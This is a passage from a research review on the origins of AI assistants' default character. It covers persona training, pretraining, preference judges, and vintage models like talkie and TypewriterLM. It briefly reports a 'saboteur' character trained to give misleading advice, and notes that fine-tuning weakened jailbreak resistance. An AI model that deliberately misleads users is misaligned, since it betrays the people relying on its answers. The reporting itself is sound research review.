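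The size of the effects differed between model families. Qwen slipped back into its original manner most often, though the second training stage helped it the most. Training made Gemma little more coherent than prompting did, perhaps because Gemma exaggerates prompted characters less than the other two do. Training on the saboteur character lowered Llama's MMLU score far more than Qwen's. The saboteur's constitution calls for misleading advice, so some of the lost points may be wrong answers given in character.

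Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except with the saboteur character. This is mostly right, although Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 percent with the loving character. *More Than Just Style* (2026) also finds little loss of ability. It covers two personality variants of each of four Llama and Qwen models on three tests, and 22 of the 24 scores changed by less than 1.2 points. Prompting for a personality lowered scores more than training did. In the smaller Llama, prompting lowered accuracy on easy science questions by about 4 points for one personality and 6 for the other, while training lowered it by less than 1 point.

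All three of Maiya and colleagues' models were trained on answers from GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged the trait contest and the coherence comparison. The models may therefore have converged partly on GLM's version of a loving assistant, which GLM may have recognised easily when judging. The experiment is thus a small demonstration of models from three companies copying a character from a fourth company's model.

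### Several recipes on one base model

Training eleven characters into one Llama also applies eleven recipes to one starting model, and the resulting defaults are very different. But the researchers wrote the constitutions to produce different characters. A better test of the copying explanation would compare assistants that separate teams built on the same base model, with each team trying only to make a good assistant.

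Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 8B are such a pair. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B as the base model for both. The study includes both assistants but measures how assigned attributes change their answers, not what they are like by default.

Zhou and colleagues gave a model the same question under two descriptions of a person that differed in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk. The model had to choose answer A or B. If z is the log odds of A (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of B), the effect of the attribute is

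d = z(question, first description) − z(question, second description)

The subtraction removes anything the two prompts have in common, including much of the default character. Suppose Llama's own caution raises the log odds of the safe answer by 1 whichever persona it plays. The increase appears in both terms and cancels, so a cautious assistant and a reckless one could have the same d.

Zhou and colleagues studied how post-training changes these effects. An attribute that shifts the log odds by 0.4 in the base model and by 0.8 after training has a gain of 2. Another that goes from 0.4 to 0.2 has a gain of 0.5, so no single multiplier describes both. They used 181 questions to estimate gains for 57 attributes in seven pairs of base and trained models, then tested those gains on 45 new questions.

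Tülu's gains didn't significantly improve predictions for Llama over a single multiplier fitted to Llama itself, and Llama's gains didn't help predict Tülu either. So there is no clear sign that the two recipes changed the base model in the same way. But in the finished assistants, Tülu's attribute effects, rescaled by one number, accounted for 70 percent of the squared size of Llama's, compared with a median of 47 percent across all pairings of the seven models. A shared base model may lead two assistants to portray a risk-taker or a retiree similarly, though this is only one pair.

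Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the default characters of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B. The trait contest would be an easy way to make one. Krishna and colleagues probably came closest when they compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but both models come from OpenAI, so their recipes were hardly independent.

Other studies fill in all four cells of the table but measure something narrower than character. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked the models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

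Models from both families became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat and more supportive of it after training on Alpaca. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training, while Alpaca raised it by only 1 point. These shifts matched the datasets, in which about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. The training recipe determined the result in this case, and both companies' models picked up their neutrality from ChatGPT, which wrote the answers in WildChat.

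Further training on standard preference data changed these stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone and writing style. Preference training may therefore affect an assistant's manner more than its opinions.

Writing style also follows the example answers used in fine-tuning. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. After they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. When they fine-tuned one Qwen base model twice, once on Llama's answers and once on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two versions apart 98.9 percent of the time.

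A classifier can score this high even if the models don't differ in character, by using small, regular habits such as frequent use of "certainly" or bold type. Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in every answer, and their classifiers still worked well. The fall to 59.8 percent is more informative, because it means that wording barely distinguished two companies' models once they had learned from the same assistant.

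Sun and colleagues also gave a classifier text from an assistant left out of its training and recorded which of the other assistants it attributed the text to. It attributed 82.8 percent of Grok 2's answers to ChatGPT, and it also tended to choose ChatGPT for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those companies' models may have learned from ChatGPT's text, or ChatGPT may have had the most average style of the group.

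### Traits that follow the base model

In some other studies, the base model matters more than the recipe. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance alone can change the outcome of training. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as naming a larger amount after a question that mentions a large number.

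Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The score is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap, so even the groups that shared a base overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

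*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied tact by having models choose what someone would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of model seemed to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the method. However, they started from models that the companies had already post-trained, so the difference between the models could come from that earlier post-training as well as from pretraining.

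A base model can also affect the training recipe itself, because when a recipe uses a reward model, developers usually build it from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom".

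To find out why, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then persisted. Closing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs from a larger dataset, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after that much data. The base versions of Llama and Gemma already had the same leanings as the reward models built on them. So if two companies follow the same written recipe but each builds the reward model from its own language model, they are training with somewhat different rewards.

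These studies are more consistent than they seem. Example answers show a model what to say about immigration and how to phrase it, and on those points they influence the model more than its base model does. They rarely show whether to let a misleading number affect an answer, and there the base model's habits persist. The persona selection model predicts this split because examples can't determine traits they give no evidence about, just as polite explanations can't determine an assistant's favourite film. Nearly every example answer shows patience, courtesy and orderliness, so the recipe probably influences these traits more than the base model does. I infer this from the results on opinions and style, since none of these studies measured those traits across all four cells.

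### Putting a persona into pretraining

The experiments so far all started from a model that a developer had already pretrained. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same. They wrote a constitution whose articles describe the values they wanted. A Qwen model then wrote short first-person comments on pretraining documents, as a character with those values would. In about 10 percent of the documents, the researchers inserted one comment at a random point, preceded by the marker that would later introduce the assistant's turn in a chat.

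The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55 percent to the text. They went into every document that a classifier had rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the persona wouldn't appear only alongside harmful material.

Minder and colleagues pretrained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, and repeated this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens:

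- an ordinary version with no comments
- a filtered version, which also had no comments and didn't learn from the harmful documents
- an early version, with comments throughout pretraining
- a late version, with the same comments only in the final stage of pretraining
- a version with the comments both throughout pretraining and again at the end

The early and late versions trained on the same tokens in a different order. All five versions then had identical fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations whose answers also expressed the persona. Even the ordinary version therefore saw many examples of the persona in post-training, and the remaining differences should come from pretraining or chance. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat many times, so the size of the chance differences is uncertain.

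The two versions with early comments followed the constitution best. On the harder questions, the early version beat the late one by 14 percentage points. The researchers also tested the versions on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results from the trial of a life-saving drug or keep quiet so that patients can still get it. The early version chose the risky option 19 points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than the ordinary one. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the versions without early comments favoured learning and creativity.

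In the smaller model, the early version scored only about 4 points higher on the dilemmas than the late version and 2 points higher than the ordinary one. The advantage may grow with scale, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards. The researchers measured these choices by the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

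The pretrained persona's effect on answers to the dilemmas depended on post-training that matched it. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning answers with the original ones from the source datasets, the early version lost most of its advantage. They call the link between the pretrained persona and the assistant "persona binding". They also removed every fine-tuning example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The early version still cited those articles 21 percent as often as it did after full fine-tuning, and the ordinary version never cited them, so part of the assistant's character came from comments that appeared only in pretraining.

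The form of the comments mattered too. In tests on the smaller model, training with third-person comments or plain summaries produced a model that followed the constitution about as well as the ordinary version did. The model evidently learned something from first-person comments that it didn't learn from descriptions.

The early version's values were also fairly durable. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened them, but they remained stronger in the versions with early comments. The late comments were enough to produce resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but the chemistry training damaged that resistance in every version. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored it.

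These results support the mechanism behind the text explanation, because a small change in pretraining text altered the assistant's values while the recipe stayed fixed. They are weaker evidence about where today's default character comes from, because ordinary web pages don't contain millions of comments from one consistent character, marked with the assistant's own marker. The constitution also concerns moral priorities, and the study didn't measure whether the models became more patient or methodical. Historical models are trained on text that leaves out everything modern, which is a far more drastic change.

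### If another character is cheap

Developers can evidently give an assistant a markedly different character without much loss on standard tests. Neither pretraining on web text nor the need to answer questions correctly forces them to use the usual character. This rules out the strongest form of the job explanation, in which a model needs that character to do the work well.

A weaker form of the job explanation is still possible, because tests like MMLU measure only some of the drawbacks of changing the character. A sarcastic assistant may answer chemistry questions as well as a patient one and still lose its users. In this explanation, users, raters and developers do most of the selecting, but none of these experiments let people choose which assistant to keep.

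The best character may also depend on the task. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that one Llama model developed different, stable personality profiles when exposed to text from different fields. On complex analytical tasks, weaker social traits were associated with better reasoning. This is a correlation from a single base model, but it suggests that selecting for analytical work alone might produce a less warm assistant than the familiar default.

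Ordinary training may still produce the usual assistant character when developers don't aim for a different one. The character experiments don't test this, because each one trained a model toward a constitution or another assistant's answers. When Maiya and colleagues told models prompted to play a character to stop role-playing, the models went back to being a generic helpful assistant, but they had already learned to be one in their developers' post-training.

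A better test would start with one of the trained characters, such as the sarcastic Llama, then apply ordinary preference training for helpfulness. The raters would judge only whether an answer solved the user's problem, and ideally would never have used a chatbot. If patience replaced the sarcasm in several model families and from several starting characters, the usual assistant would look like an attractor of training. If the sarcasm merely faded, as the values in Minder and colleagues' models did during the chemistry training, that would show only that a character weakens when training does not maintain it.

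## Assistants built from historical text

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Text written before 1931 contains no chatbot transcripts, reviews of ChatGPT or guidance on how an AI assistant should talk, but it does contain advice from physicians, solicitors, governesses and writers of household manuals. If a model trained only on this text learned to answer questions and turned out patient, orderly and quick to add a caveat, it couldn't have picked up that character from chatbots on the web.

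Pythia's pretraining text also predates chatbot transcripts, but much of it is modern and includes forums where strangers solve each other's problems and science fiction about helpful computers. Vintage models are trained without any of this material. The hard part is turning them into assistants, because no example assistant conversations existed in 1930.

### talkie and its web-trained twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out that today's models are all closely related because each learned from the web, either directly or through another model's output. A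 model trained on a different source could show which traits belong to language models in general and which come from the web.

For comparison, the talkie developers trained a twin model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Comparing the two models tests the text explanation because nearly everything except the pretraining text is the same. However, the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers the twin only as a base model, so there is no matched pair of assistants.

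The two base models do differ in the kind of prose to which they assign high probability. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions with answers from texts published between 1831 and 1930. One part measures whether a model gives the highest probability to a genuine answer or to one of several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that called for a short passage from a particular setting, such as an American magazine of the 1870s, talkie ranked the genuine passage highest 24.9 percent of the time and the twin 13.6 percent. On fill-in questions, the figures were 39.5 and 18.2 percent. Style matters a lot in answers this long, and models trained on modern text often assign higher probability to modern phrasing.

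talkie does about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halves the gap. Levine and colleagues partly blame poor scans. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old print learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up raised this to about 70 percent. If talkie handles a character clumsily, the cause may therefore be transcription errors rather than the age of the text.

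### How talkie became an assistant

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made training conversations because these would have brought in modern knowledge, modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant. They built their own post-training in three steps:

1. They extracted questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias, and fine-tuned the base model on them. One source was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859.
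2. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document or continuing a conversation. talkie wrote the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and DPO trained talkie toward the ones Claude preferred. On prompts kept out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had talkie converse with Claude Opus 4.6, kept the better conversations and fine-tuned talkie on those.

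Only the first step relies on historical answers alone. In the second, Claude doesn't write any of the answers, but its preferences still change talkie's manner. In theory, this kind of training aims for the following result:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here P_old(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y before training, and r(y) is the judge's score for that answer. The constant β limits how far training can move the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model formats 2 percent of its answers as numbered lists, and that the judge's higher scores for lists multiply their weight by 100. After training, lists have a weight of 200 against 98 for everything else, so they make up 67 percent of answers.

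Something like this seems to have happened to an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters, which was "speaking in listicles", or numbered-list web articles, after reinforcement learning. Old books contain plenty of numbered lists, such as recipes and rules of conduct, so the judge only had to favour a format the model could already produce. A modern judge can bring back other habits of modern assistants in the same way, including caveats, balance and polite closing remarks, if the old text contains examples of them.

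The third step adds a more direct influence because it trains talkie on conversations with Claude. Claude presumably played the user, but talkie's replies still had to suit a modern conversation partner. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and they hope to use vintage base models as judges in future. Such a judge would still have its own preferences, as reward models built on Gemma and Llama do, but they would come from old text.

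The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 is hard to interpret because Claude also supplied the training preferences. But other tests confirm that talkie became more useful. On *Chronologic*'s writing tasks, talkie's content score rose from 12.6 to 32.9 out of 100, although the judges were again Claude models. A separate classifier, trained to estimate when a text was written, dated the base model's prose an average of 30 years later than the date it had been asked to imitate, compared with 13 years for the tuned model. Training with a modern judge therefore didn't stop talkie from writing period prose on request.

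Underwood and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell genuine historical passages from text written by language models. On a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from genuine text, talkie scored 32.6 before post-training and 32.1 after. By this measure, talkie already sounded like a language model before Claude was involved in its training. They conclude that no model is fully free of a shared style, although a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on period text reached 88.4.

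This shared style may have little to do with the Assistant. The classifier could be detecting repetition or muddled logic, which one would expect from a weak base model. The prompts also asked for passages from particular historical settings, so the scores don't measure how talkie answers when it speaks as itself.

### Text from after the cutoff

Some later text got into talkie's training data because library catalogues sometimes misdate books, and new editions of old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the documents for telltale phrases, but the 7-billion-parameter version still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

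These leaks seem to be small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) asked several vintage models about historical events and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to mark the answers. The tuned talkie added correct information on about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9 percent), and never gave the correct year as well. On events before the cutoff, it added correct information in 53.3 percent of cases, or 34.5 percent if the year also had to be correct.

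The same researchers traced leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. It gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and an early version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were long-running serials that the library had catalogued under the year they began. The journal of the US House of Representatives started in 1789, so its volumes from the 1960s passed the date filter.

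Leaks like these matter less than post-training for the question of where the assistant character comes from. A model can learn about civil rights law from a stray 1960s volume, but not about ChatGPT. Later social attitudes are harder to rule out because, as Luo and colleagues note, one can detect them only by eliciting particular answers and judging them.

### TypewriterLM and answers limited to old words

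TypewriterLM came out in June 2026. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from between 1700 and 1913, almost 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library. To keep modern language out of post-training as well, Luo and colleagues required every word of an example answer to appear in the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. For example, an answer based on a baking passage that contains neither "happy" nor "help" can't open with "I'm happy to help".

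The researchers tuned TypewriterLM separately on two sets of examples. History-LIMA is named after LIMA, a modern dataset built on the idea that a small number of good examples is enough, but all of History-LIMA's answers come from historical text. It has 1,000 single questions and answers plus 30 longer dialogues, 15 of which use speeches from the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864 as the assistant's lines. For the second set, History-SelfInstruct, the researchers trained TypewriterLM's base model to write questions to fit historical answers, which gave them 287,860 pairs.

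Modern models still had some influence. Claude Opus wrote the History-LIMA questions, which people then reviewed, and a language model filtered the examples in both sets for quality. But the tuning included no freely written modern answers and no preference training, so there was less opportunity than with talkie for a modern assistant's manner to carry over.

To check whether vintage models respect their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues measured how well each one predicts descriptions of historical events from before and after its cutoff. They tested both base and tuned versions, so the scores also show how tuning affected prediction. The measure is bits per byte:

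bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and each extra bit means half the probability. Dividing by the length in bytes lets us compare texts of different lengths and models that split words differently. A byte is about one letter in English. Lower scores mean better predictions.

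| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| TypewriterLM, History-SelfInstruct | 1.227 | 1.616 |
| TypewriterLM, History-LIMA | 1.958 | 2.540 |
| talkie, base | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| talkie, tuned | 1.320 | 1.870 |

A 100-letter description of an old event takes 123.5 bits to encode with TypewriterLM's base version and 122.7 with the version tuned on History-SelfInstruct, so the two predict it almost equally well. It takes 195.8 bits with the version tuned on History-LIMA, which assigns it a probability about 2⁷² times lower than the base version does.

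Repetition is a more likely cause of the rise in surprise scores than modern influence. The model went through History-LIMA's roughly one thousand examples 15 times but through the much larger set only once, and so much repetition can make a model worse at predicting anything unlike the examples. Modern material should make later events less surprising, but tuning on History-LIMA raised the scores for earlier and later events by the same 58 percent. talkie's scores rose by only about 16 percent, even though Claude had a much larger part in its training.

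The scored sentences also come from Wikipedia's timelines, so they are modern summaries of old events. The test measures knowledge of the events together with familiarity with Wikipedia's style, but not how well the models predict prose from the period.

A model's score for predicting text shows little about its character, because nobody is replying to anyone in the scored text. A model could learn to answer questions in a different persona without changing its score. The score doesn't track the quality of answers either. On 376 prompts that don't require modern knowledge, GPT-4o-mini compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, another vintage model. The TypewriterLM version tuned on History-LIMA won 46.5 percent of the comparisons and the other version won 42.0 percent, even though the History-LIMA version was worse at predicting text.

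That comparison is relevant to the copying explanation, because GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model wrote freely, and TypewriterLM nearly matched it without any such answers. A model can evidently learn to answer requests usefully without imitating a modern assistant's prose, although GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size and the judge was a modern assistant.

One could study character by giving each version a question and two replies with the same facts, one patient and one curt, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. If tuning on purely historical answers made the patient reply more likely, this would be evidence that a patient manner doesn't depend on modern examples.

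### How the vintage assistants answer

The published answers from these models are anecdotes, and developers and journalists tend to choose the amusing ones, but they still show some of the Assistant's manner. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes talkie on how a gentleman pays a call. He sends up his card, waits in the drawing room, leaves after a few minutes' conversation and doesn't call more than once a fortnight in winter. The advice is clear, courteous and well ordered. It also reads like a page from an etiquette manual, and talkie learned to answer questions from such manuals.

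Another answer is closer in structure to what an assistant today might write. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie called a second world war doubtful because the nations have had enough of fighting. It then listed reasons for concern, including tensions between China and Japan, and concluded that peace depends on a "multitude of factors". A newspaper editorial from 1930 might have had the same structure, and Claude's ratings may have encouraged the balance, so this answer can't show whether old text alone would have produced it.

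These assistants' answers rarely express doubt. A reader of Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen's newsletter, asked talkie who Wallace Stevens was. The answer was that the poet was born in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and had published several volumes of verse. Stevens was born in Reading, Pennsylvania, and had published one volume by 1930, but the answer showed no uncertainty. TypewriterLM's answers are just as confident. When asked what "gear" means, its answer was that the word "applies only to the things used in connection with the locomotive and cars".

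The fictional assistant in Anthropic's 2021 prompt, by contrast, readily admitted doubt. Encyclopedias and dictionaries seldom contain such admissions, so a model that learns from them has few examples to follow. Another possible reason is that a weak model may be unable to tell what it doesn't know. talkie's self-knowledge is limited. Duvenaud, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, believes talkie can't work out its own cutoff date, and it has no system prompt that gives the date.

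These answers also lack other habits of modern assistants, such as asking what the user means, offering further help and mentioning being an AI. It is unclear whether talkie would be warm with an unhappy user, because questions about etiquette, geopolitics and definitions give it little reason to be.

Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using Talkie to talking to "an educated gentleman". One would expect the Assistant to draw on roughly this kind of human character, but it may reflect who got into print. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly represents elite experience. A corpus with more speech from dockworkers and housemaids might produce a different default character, even with the same post-training.

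Some historians object to treating the chatbot as a voice from the past. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises the chatbot's tagline, "an LM from 1930", for suggesting that the user is talking with someone from that year. The objection also applies to the chatbot's manner, since Claude's judgments shaped its politeness.

talkie's moral opinions seem to have stayed further from a modern assistant's than its manner has. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict its moral verdicts on four situations. One situation was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49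 to 4.66 among those who had used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who had used GPT-5.5.

Participants knew which kind of model they had, so the label may have contributed to the difference. Yakura and colleagues also caution that the two models differ in style, ability and how readily they refuse, and that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff. But if talkie's opinions remain old-fashioned, that would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training usually changes an assistant's style more than its stances. Claude rated talkie on how well it followed instructions, so an answer expressing disapproval of working wives could still score well.

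### Larger models and persona space

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. In April, Breen reported in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that a larger model was in training. It doesn't seem to have come out yet, and in September Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest of its kind. Yakura and colleagues kept the main part of their experiment short and structured partly because talkie is less coherent in long conversations. This would also make it hard to test talkie for the kind of drift that Lu and colleagues found.

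Vintage models are spreading to other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one in Classical Chinese, intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs. If researchers trained such a model to answer questions using only Chinese texts, they could check whether the courteous adviser is specific to English-language print.

Nobody seems to have measured the persona space of a vintage model, although talkie and its twin are free to download. One could give both base models short descriptions of the same characters, leaving out the hacker, the gamer and any others unknown in 1930, and have them continue the text. Comparing the roles' loadings on each model's PC1, the main dimension, would show whether that dimension depends on modern text. A close match would mean it can arise without text from chatbots or the web.

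The default character's position can only be found in assistants, so the twin would need post-training too. Ideally, researchers would train both base models twice, once with Claude as the judge and once with a vintage model. If only the two assistants judged by Claude were patient and full of caveats, that character would have come from the judge. If both assistants built from the twin had it and neither built from talkie did, it would have come from modern text. All four assistants might also have it. In that case it would require neither modern text nor a modern judge, though it could still come from the advisers who were already common in books by 1930.
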